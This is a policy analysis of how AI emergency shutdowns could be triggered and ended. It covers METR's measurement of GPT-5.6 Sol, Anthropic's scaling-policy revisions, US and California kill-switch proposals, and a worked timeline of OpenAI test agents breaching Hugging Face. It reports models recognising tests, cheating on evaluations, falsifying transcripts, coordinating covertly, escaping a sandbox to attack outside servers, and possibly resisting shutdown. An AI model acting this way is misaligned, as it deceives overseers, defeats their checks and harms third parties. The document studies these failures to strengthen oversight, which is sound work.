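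A government would face the same difficulty if it tied an AI measure to a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen. Suppose the government will shut down a model if the market price implies a 60 per cent chance of disaster, and a shutdown would cut that chance to 5 per cent. Traders who expect a shutdown should bet on 5 per cent, which is too low to cause one, while traders who expect no shutdown should bet on 60 per cent, which causes one. An official could instead treat the price as advice, but a trader who wanted a shutdown could still try to move it.

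### AI systems that recognise a test

A capability trigger depends on a model doing its best in a test, and a behaviour trigger depends on it behaving as it would in ordinary use. A model that can recognise the test may not do either. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often tell records of tests from records of real use, though less reliably than people could. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models to take fewer covert actions. The models did so, but they also became more likely to recognise the tests, which appeared to explain part of the improvement.

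METR (2026) ran into a more immediate problem in June 2026, when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited, and in one case it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR could treat those attempts in several ways:

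| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a law had required action at 50 hours, whether it applied would have depended on how it counted cheating, and few legislators would think to write a rule for that. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but an automatic trigger needs a number. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may be due to the test.

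METR was reassured that the cheating and concealment were fairly obvious, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught them. But METR had also seen the model reason about the test environment, and the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A trigger based on the number of violations caught would then fail to fire in the most dangerous case.

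Regulators could keep some tests secret and make them resemble ordinary work, so that a model is less likely to recognise them. Such tests cost more, and a developer cannot easily challenge a result from a test it has not seen. Regulators could also compare test results with records of what the model does inside the company, including its written reasoning. METR praises OpenAI for not training its model to make that reasoning look better, since such training would have encouraged the model to hide its intentions. The comparison requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which METR says testing before release does not provide. The developer may also have to forgo training on the reasoning, which is an easy way to improve how its model appears.

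### The author who rewrites the rule

Anthropic's safety policy shows what can happen when one organisation writes the rule, measures its own position and can change the threshold. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards once a model became capable enough, for instance at helping to make biological weapons, and said it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a "binary trigger". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge.

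Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. Governments had acted slowly. One company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone, and Anthropic cited RAND's view that security against the most capable attackers would probably require help from the national security community.

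The policy also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures.

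Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes another problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but the incentive resembles the one behind bunching, with a company's judgement in place of a contract's estimated value.

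Some earlier changes also came close to when the rule would apply. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows that the company narrowed a security standard on 14 May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders, the same month it first had to apply the standard. A forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of retreating as it was about to announce the model concerned. Karnofsky says that some staff had thought the standard covered even technical employees with authorised access, a goal he thinks was unrealistic in the time available.

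On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that threshold and the next one up with a single threshold. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new threshold matches how Anthropic had previously measured the higher one. The timing doesn't prove that the model prompted the change, since Karnofsky had been pressing for a rewrite for about a year.

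Critics mostly accept that the old policy was unworkable but object to how Anthropic had presented it. In his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, though he thanks the company for admitting it beforehand. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Habryka thinks the company was right to abandon the policy but should still answer for publishing it. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company justifies one small step after another.

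Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, and that binding commitments can tie a company to measures that turn out to be bad for safety. Since its second version, the policy had also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, think it is better for the company to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not keep, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The critics have the stronger case on trust, since a pledge that many employees described as binding earned the company goodwill that a statement of intentions might not have. The two sides disagree less than they appear to about whether Anthropic should have kept the pledge.

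On 30 November 2026 Anthropic held back a model although no rule required it to. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes the decision more broadly as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The decision is evidence against the view that only a binding pledge can make a company wait, but the company also decides when the delay ends.

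In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation and writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. An outside body could impose that requirement by controlling the rule, so that a developer could not loosen a threshold without that body's consent. Anthropic's arrangements only partly do this. Its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. In April 2026 the company gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

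Mistakes last longer when an outside custodian controls the trigger. In 2024 Anthropic found that testing its models every three months was leading to rushed work, and extended the interval to six months. An outside custodian might have taken months to agree, or refused because the change looked like a retreat. One compromise would let the developer tighten a threshold at once, but any loosening would need approval and would apply only to models whose training had not yet started. That last restriction would also address the commitment problem that Kydland and Prescott identified, because the developer could not make an exception for its current model.

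Custody of one company's rule would not address Anthropic's point about competitors. Anthropic concludes in its policy that third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. This is hard to reconcile with relying on voluntary policies. Mengesha and colleagues observe that such policies tend to give way to commercial pressure when nobody verifies or enforces them.

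### Influencing an official

When an official decides by private judgement, companies don't know the threshold, so they cannot bunch just below it. But they can try to persuade the official, which they could not do with a formula. Karnofsky reports that policymakers care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the AI industry too much. Developers know most about what is feasible, and they benefit if officials think less is feasible.

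Companies can also choose what officials see. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve METR's published account. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight. An official who read only approved accounts could not tell what a less cooperative company had removed.

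A government could require developers to hand over every result from a specified set of tests, and require officials to publish a record of whom they met before deciding. Developers might then run fewer tests of their own to avoid producing results they would have to disclose, so the specified set has to be large enough that officials do not depend on voluntary tests. Publishing the record immediately could reveal a security flaw before anyone had fixed it, or discourage employees from reporting dangers. It may have to appear after a delay and leave out the names of people who report dangers in confidence.

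## Combining automatic steps with human decisions

In a hybrid design, the rule and the official can make up for each other's weaknesses. The five designs described here differ most in what happens if the official does nothing. Officials could easily do nothing because a warning arrives at night, their advisers disagree, or they do not want responsibility for the decision.

### A provisional measure that lapses unless confirmed

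As soon as an indicator crosses a threshold, a rule starts a limited measure, which ends at a set time unless an official confirms it. Suppose a cloud provider's monitors detect an AI agent copying its own weights to an outside computer. The provider's systems cut the agent's internet access for 72 hours. An official receives the evidence immediately and can extend the cut-off or lift it early.

This approach suits cases where harm grows faster than officials can convene and the measure is easy to undo. The official still has to decide, but the agent can do much less damage in the meantime. A false activation interrupts service for at most 72 hours.

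The time limit is hard to choose. A 24-hour cut-off that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would end on Saturday evening, perhaps before the right people had read the evidence. A two-week limit would avoid that but make a false activation much more disruptive. An agent that works against its operator might also learn the limit and stay quiet until its access returned.

The designer must also decide what happens if the alarm is still on when the automatic measure expires. If the rule can act again, the measure may continue for months without anyone confirming it, but if it can't, access returns while the danger remains. American stock exchanges allow each of their short trading halts only once a day. An AI rule could allow one repeat and send the second alarm to a more senior official.

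Confirmation can also become a formality, because an official who lifts a measure shortly before a disaster will be blamed personally, while one who confirms a needless measure can point to the alarm. Officials would find it harder to confirm every measure if they had to cite evidence beyond the original alarm.

### A measure that takes effect unless vetoed

In one design, a measure is announced automatically and takes effect after a set period unless an official vetoes it. If the period is two hours and harm doubles every six hours, the harm grows by about 26 per cent during the wait. If that increase is too large, the measure can start at once and officials can have two hours to cancel it. Either way, the measure goes ahead if nobody responds.

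An automatic trigger that officials can veto works well when they are more likely to act too late than too early. A company that wants an exception has to persuade an official to sign a veto that others can see, rather than to ask for one more report. That makes it harder for a government to abandon an announced commitment in the way Kydland and Prescott described.

The main danger is that no competent person is available to stop a false activation, or that cancelling it is slow, as it was in Hawaii. Announcing a delay also gives customers time to rush to act before it ends, as they might when a known threshold is near. An AI agent that learns of the shutdown from the announcement may copy itself elsewhere. After several false alarms, officials may start vetoing out of habit.

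Whether a measure should end or continue when nobody responds depends on which mistake would do more harm, so the rule for setting thresholds applies here too. In the invented example for that rule, a single alarm justified throttling the model but not shutting it down. If the harms of wrongly continuing and wrongly ending each measure are in the same ratio as the harms of wrongly starting and wrongly withholding it, throttling should continue unless an official vetoes it, while a shutdown should lapse unless an official confirms it. The same alarm could start both measures, with different defaults.

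### A duty to meet and explain

A rule can also impose duties on officials without restricting the AI system. When a measurement crosses the threshold, a named body must meet within a fixed time. If it does not declare an emergency, it must explain why to the legislature or the public.

A rule requiring the WHO's expert committee to meet within 14 days of the first report would have removed much of the delay over Ebola in West Africa. The committee first met 136 days after the first report, and the rule would have brought it together by 6 April 2014, four months earlier. Members might still have advised against a declaration, as the committee on eastern Congo later did, partly for a reason outside the legal definition. If members had to state in writing whether each legal criterion was met, they would have to apply the legal test or admit that they were using a different one.

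A false activation leads only to a meeting, so the threshold can be low. The single detector in the earlier example gave about nine false alarms a year. If ten people spent three hours on each, the total would be about 270 working hours a year, which would cost far less than one needless shutdown.

A meeting is too slow for an emergency that grows within minutes. In slower emergencies, the most likely failure is an empty explanation, such as a statement that officials continue to monitor the situation. A rule could require them to name the evidence that would change their minds and the date of their next meeting. Frequent meetings may also lead senior members to send deputies who cannot make decisions. Some officials may declare an emergency they do not believe in, because refusing to declare one could embarrass them later.

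### A condition that permits an official to act

A law can give an official a power once a defined event has happened and let the official decide whether to use it. The American bank rescue of March 2023 relied on such a power, which allowed officials to guarantee every deposit but did not require them to.

The condition protects the public from an official who acts without good reason, while letting the official fit the measure to the event. It does not prevent paralysis, because the official can still choose to wait. It also gives little protection if almost any event satisfies it.

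The main federal proposal for AI emergencies has this structure. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security "may order" a company to take proportionate action after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. An incident can be any of these:

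- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut an AI system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

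The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer can no longer switch it off for them.

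Only one of the four kinds of incident requires deaths or financial losses, so the Secretary could act earlier than under a law triggered only by harm. But the definition of loss of control is so broad that, read literally, it could cover a shopping agent that keeps ordering goods after its user tells it to stop. An automatic trigger with that definition would go off constantly. The definition also does little to limit the Secretary, because large AI developers probably have such incidents often.

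The power is also narrow because the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". Strong evidence that one is about to happen would not be enough.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and a failure to answer counts as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours could wait seven days with its system switched off. It also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

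### An operator who may stop the system without asking

The people who run a system can have written authority to stop it without anyone's approval. Operators of American nuclear reactors, for example, start many of the unplanned rapid shutdowns themselves. An operator who is watching can decide within a minute and usually knows the system better than any official.

Giving operators the authority to stop a system fails when stopping it would hurt them or their employer. An engineer who expects to lose a job for using that authority is unlikely to use it, even if it is in writing. A company can promise not to punish anyone who stops a system in good faith, and can require senior approval for a restart but not for a stop. Operators also see only their own company's systems. Two companies might each notice a small oddity and carry on, unaware that both were part of the same attack.

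Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require companies selling advanced models in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the companies would decide when to use it, Anews reports. On 16 September Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought the Senate's unanimous consent to advance the bill, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy feared that another study would cause further delay.

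Kennedy's approach gives officials no power they could abuse. It would help most if a company wanted to stop its model but couldn't, and would not help if the company preferred to keep a dangerous model running.

### California's backstop

California's proposal relies first on companies to contain a system that has gone wrong. If they refuse, state officials could order a shutdown, CalMatters reports. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to study kill switches, about two years after he vetoed a bill requiring them, according to The Indian Express (2026). The state published the resulting recommendations in mid-November.

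UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal under which officials could issue an emergency order only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

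Unlike the Homeland Security Secretary, California's officials could act before an incident, but they would need "compelling evidence", which is a demanding standard. In the invented example, an alarm that was correct 9 per cent of the time justified throttling, but few judges would call it compelling evidence. The legislature could keep that standard for a complete shutdown and accept weaker evidence for a short, mild restriction.

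### A pause written into law, and three sets of principles

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies could not train or modify such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, changed or disabled.

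*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House research paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), recommends that governments create crisis powers in advance, with "pre-defined trigger conditions" and democratic accountability. It also calls for investment in technical tools, including shutdown protocols and circuit breakers, and for a formal crisis-response mandate for public AI safety and security institutes, which now mostly advise and monitor. The paper's case studies suggest that responses work best when institutions and monitoring already exist.

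The Cato Institute focuses on restraining the official. It would require independent scrutiny of a developer's internal warning before the warning could justify a declaration, and it suggests relying on findings by a technical body with no ties to the company involved. Legislatures would list the powers available in an AI emergency and leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property. Requiring an outside finding makes it harder for a governor to declare an emergency for convenience, but it slows the decision unless the technical body is on call and already has access to the company's data.

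*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) builds on China's emergency system, which divides its work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Official guidance from September 2025 applies these phases to generative AI and sorts incidents into four levels of severity. The paper proposes that regulators require developers to publish in advance the tests they will run, the capability thresholds that will trigger added safeguards, and the safeguards themselves. The proposal covers only prevention and monitoring, and the paper compares it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. It leaves open who declares an emergency.

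| Proposal | Condition | Who decides | "May" or "must" | Review | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | May | Secretary reconsiders, then a federal court; order stays in force | No date |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Company's own judgement | Company | Must have a switch, may use it | No government order to review | No government order to end |
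| California recommendations | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | State officials | May | Court; order takes effect meanwhile | When the imminent danger has passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (pause) | Computing above a set amount | Congress, by passing the bill | Must | New department adjusts the amount yearly | When the department has its staff and rules |
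| Wilkinson and colleagues | Defined in advance | Government | For each government to settle | Democratic accountability | For each government to settle |
| Cato Institute | Objective, verifiable findings | Governor | May | Legislature, within about 14 days | Lapses unless ratified, then a fixed period |
| Zhang and colleagues | A model crosses a capability threshold | Developer, under its published policy | Must, by prior commitment | For regulators to settle | For the policy to settle |

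### Whether any proposal is automatic

None of these proposals would shut down an AI system automatically in an emergency. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest, because no official would have to order it. But it would start when the bill became law and cover every system above the threshold, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Under the policies Zhang and colleagues propose, a test result would oblige a developer to add safeguards, but the developer would run and interpret the test.

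The mandatory steps in the AI Kill Switch Act come after the Secretary decides to issue an order. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must then check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress. The Secretary does not have to report on a decision not to issue an order.

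Cato's limits likewise apply only to a governor who declares an emergency. The proposals therefore guard much better against officials who act wrongly than against those who fail to act.

Requiring the Secretary to decide would be a modest change. After a company reported an incident, the Secretary could have 24 hours to order a measure or explain the refusal in writing. But the House bill gives companies 15 days to report, so the decision might not come until day 16. California's panel recommends cutting the state's reporting period from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. If the House bill adopted that limit, the decision would come within three days.

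### How far the proposals have moved

No proposal had become law by late November 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Rep. Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the congressional term ended on 3 January. His party elected him chair of its House caucus on 18 November, which may help the bill in the next Congress if it fails in this one.

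The Senate was already reluctant to act on AI before Paul objected to Kennedy's bill. The day before, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators in both parties expected no AI legislation to move soon. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is still in committee in both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis from 18 November, finds bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

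California may move first. Its recommendations aren't binding until legislators act, but they could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". A federal law could limit what the state can do. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting and outside audits, as the bill was introduced. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one.

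### Ending the measure

An emergency measure can end on a set date, without anyone's agreement, or when a condition is met. California's recommendations use a condition, the passing of the imminent danger, so the shutdown continues until an official or a judge accepts that the danger has passed. Cato combines the two by letting declarations expire after a fixed period and requiring a new vote and new evidence for each renewal.

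A deadline for ratification works only if the legislature can meet in time. If California's governor had issued a 14-day order on 18 November 2026, it would have lapsed on 2 December, five days before legislators were due back. Such a law needs a quick way to recall the legislature, or a small standing committee with the power to ratify.

Expiry is also riskier for an AI shutdown order than for a curfew. If legislators deadlock over renewal, a system that escaped its operator's control could return to full service. The order could instead expire in stages. A shutdown that nobody renewed would become throttling, with the system serving a small group of customers under close monitoring, and the throttling would end at a later date. Engineers could then check the repaired system in use before everyone depended on it again.

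No one who benefits from delay should control a condition for ending the measure. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the pause would last until the new department was fully staffed. An administration hostile to AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one friendly to AI could fill them quickly and write weak rules.

Whoever imposes a measure may be reluctant to lift it, since lifting it early can look like admitting a mistake. Someone else could decide when to lift it, but would need time to learn the facts. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company's first appeal goes to the Secretary who issued the order. Lifting a measure should at least not require more signatures than imposing it, as lifting the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did. The order should also state what the company must show and who will test it, so that the company can begin the repair on the first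 day.

### Proving that a shutdown works

A developer usually can't shut down an AI system by cutting the power in one place. The Indian Express explains that AI systems run in data centres around the world, with backup equipment that saves their work during a failure. The system may also interfere with a shutdown. When the House bill appeared, Semafor reported that models can copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the off switch, and that people had already caught them trying all three.

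A convincing test of a shutdown has to cover more than the main service. Inspectors would check that every data centre had stopped running the model, that the passwords and access keys held by the model's agents no longer worked, and that no copy was running elsewhere. They would need records from cloud companies as well as the developer, because a copy on rented computers would not appear in the developer's logs.

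California's panel wants developers to demonstrate before an emergency that they can shut down their models. Random Lengths News describes this as a call for "verified" containment plans. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, but it would not require a drill, and it would require an audit only after a real order. A company would also avoid a violation if it corrected a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is lenient toward honest companies, but a company could learn during an emergency that its switch was broken and still have a month to repair it without penalty.

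A few successful drills are weak evidence that a shutdown switch is reliable. A switch that fails half the time would pass four drills in a row about 6 per cent of the time. One that fails one time in ten would pass 20 in a row about 12 per cent of the time, and 20 drills would take five years if held quarterly, as American stock exchanges do. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a switch fails less than 1 per cent of the time, a company would need about 300 drills without a failure. It could reach that number by testing parts of the system often, such as one data centre a day, and rehearsing a complete shutdown much less often. The full rehearsals would still be necessary because partial tests miss faults that appear only when everything stops at once.

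The number of drills is also less informative if the model can recognise them, because it might cooperate with a rehearsal and resist a real shutdown. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the controls outside the model's reach, for instance in the network equipment, and by running some drills without warning. The Indian Express reports that some experts have suggested building the switch into the chips, although redesigning chips could take years.

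Hackers may also forge a shutdown order, so drills should test staff as well as equipment, including whether they refuse a convincing forgery and how long they take to verify a genuine order.

### Stopping a model that hospitals need

Losing a model is more dangerous for a hospital or an electricity company than for most businesses. The Indian Express warns that because power grids and financial systems are closely connected, an abrupt shutdown could disrupt daily life and make cyberattacks easier.

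The AI Kill Switch Act deals with this mainly in advance. When writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, the Secretary has to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require milder steps than a shutdown, such as throttling or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. When issuing an order, however, the Secretary must make it proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and the bill does not mention the harm from the shutdown itself. A hospital would learn of the order only after the Secretary had issued it.

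Good preparation changes which measures are worthwhile. In the earlier example, a shutdown was justified only if the emergency had at least a 29 per cent chance of being real. If working backups cut the cost of a needless shutdown from $2 billion to $200 million, that threshold falls to about 4 per cent. An alarm that was correct 9 per cent of the time would then justify a shutdown if the only alternative were to do nothing.

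An earlier version of the same model is the easiest backup to arrange, but it may share the fault that caused the shutdown. A model from another company is less likely to share it, though that company may not have enough computing capacity. If a developer serving 40 per cent of all customers had to stop, its competitors would need to handle about two thirds more work. Hospitals could reserve capacity in advance, or have staff regularly practise working without AI. A hospital can find out which option works by switching off its AI service for a few hours on a quiet day.

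Officials could also exempt hospitals and utilities and stop the model for everyone else. This would work well if the danger came from criminals using the public version, because the exempt customers are known and few. It would be much less safe if the model were acting against its operators, since hospitals and power companies are among the places where it could do the most harm. In that case these customers would need to move to another system before the shutdown, and the execution delay should include the time this takes.

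## Worked example: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face under three designs

In August 2026, OpenAI published a timeline of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, much of it precise to the minute. The timeline makes it possible to estimate when an automatic halt, an official's declaration and a provisional halt would each have taken effect.

### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of hidden data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had run the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure everything they could do. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

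Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another, got out of the test environment and reached the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses the agents' messages and written reasoning to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the automated scorer. They expected the scorer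 to check how they had obtained the hidden data, but OpenAI's version did not.

Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took passwords and keys for several internal systems. According to the account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to concern hacking tests. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source, and said so publicly the next day.

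### Who saw the warnings

| Date | Warning | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI reports no halt |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network | On-call staff, who traced it to the hacking test | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
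| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, which had crashed | Incident responders | They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unidentified AI agents | The public | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe |
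| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Security staff | They began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

The June responders knew that agents were passing messages to one another. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They repaired the service, which erased the messages, and restarted the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

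That reading is fair, although the two failures differ. In June, people had the evidence and judged it too weak to justify a halt, which is close to paralysis. In July, the people deciding lacked some of the evidence their colleagues had. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". METR did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the account of who knew what comes only from the company.

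### An automatic halt

Suppose a rule stops every run of a test as soon as any agent in it makes an unauthorised connection to the internet. Agents first did so after the repair at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, so the halt would have begun at about that time. They first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, about 76 hours later. Even if engineers had needed a whole day to stop every run, they would have finished about 52 hours before the extraction. The halt would probably have prevented the attack entirely.

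If the rule had existed in May, it would have triggered a halt on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. The halt might also have changed the model. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of its systems had become more common during training, because agents sometimes earned a reward for it. We can only guess how much an earlier halt would have changed this.

The rule needed three things that OpenAI may not have had: an accurate list of which runs were allowed online, a way to trace each connection to the run responsible, and records kept out of the agents' reach. Tracing connections was difficult because the agents' requests went through a shared internal service. METR found that agents had made false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed, though all of them looked like small experiments.

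The rule also needed a way to stop every run at once, because stopping many of them did not end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. The attack slowed, and about 23 hours later the remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's private code. A rule that stopped only the agent that triggered it would probably have achieved much less, since others were looking for the same way out.

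A halt would not have removed what the agents had left behind, either. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Engineers would have had to search the shared systems for such material before restarting any test.

### A declaration by an official

Under the second design, nothing stops until a government official declares an emergency. The earliest public sign was Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, three days after the attack ended, so the estimated benefit to Hugging Face of a declaration that day is zero.

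The official would also not have known whom to act against. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had told law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI's admission came five days later. Schneier, a security expert, argues that the attack would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. An official who felt pressure to act on 17 July might have blamed a foreign government for an American company's test.

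A broad order could have hurt the victim as well. Hugging Face used AI to spot the intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models would not process the attack data, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own computers. Its investigators would have lost that tool if an official had ordered everyone to stop using advanced models.

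After 20 July an official could at least have directed a declaration at the right company. OpenAI had already begun stopping the test by then, but it did not report that the research model's whole family was shut down until 23 July, and it found another version still running on 29 July. The estimated benefit of a declaration on 21 July is that those remaining systems would have been shut down a few days sooner.

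The official could have done better if the law had required OpenAI to report the earlier warnings. These are the estimated dates by which reports would have arrived, assuming that each warning had to be reported and that the period began on the day staff saw it:

| Warning | 15 days to report | 48 hours to report |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 10 June | 28 May |
| 27 June | 12 July | 29 June |
| 5 July | 20 July | 7 July |

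Under a 15-day reporting deadline, only the May warning would have reached the official before the attack, but a 48-hour deadline would have brought in all three warnings. The official would then have had the complete history in one file, which the leaders of OpenAI's July response lacked.

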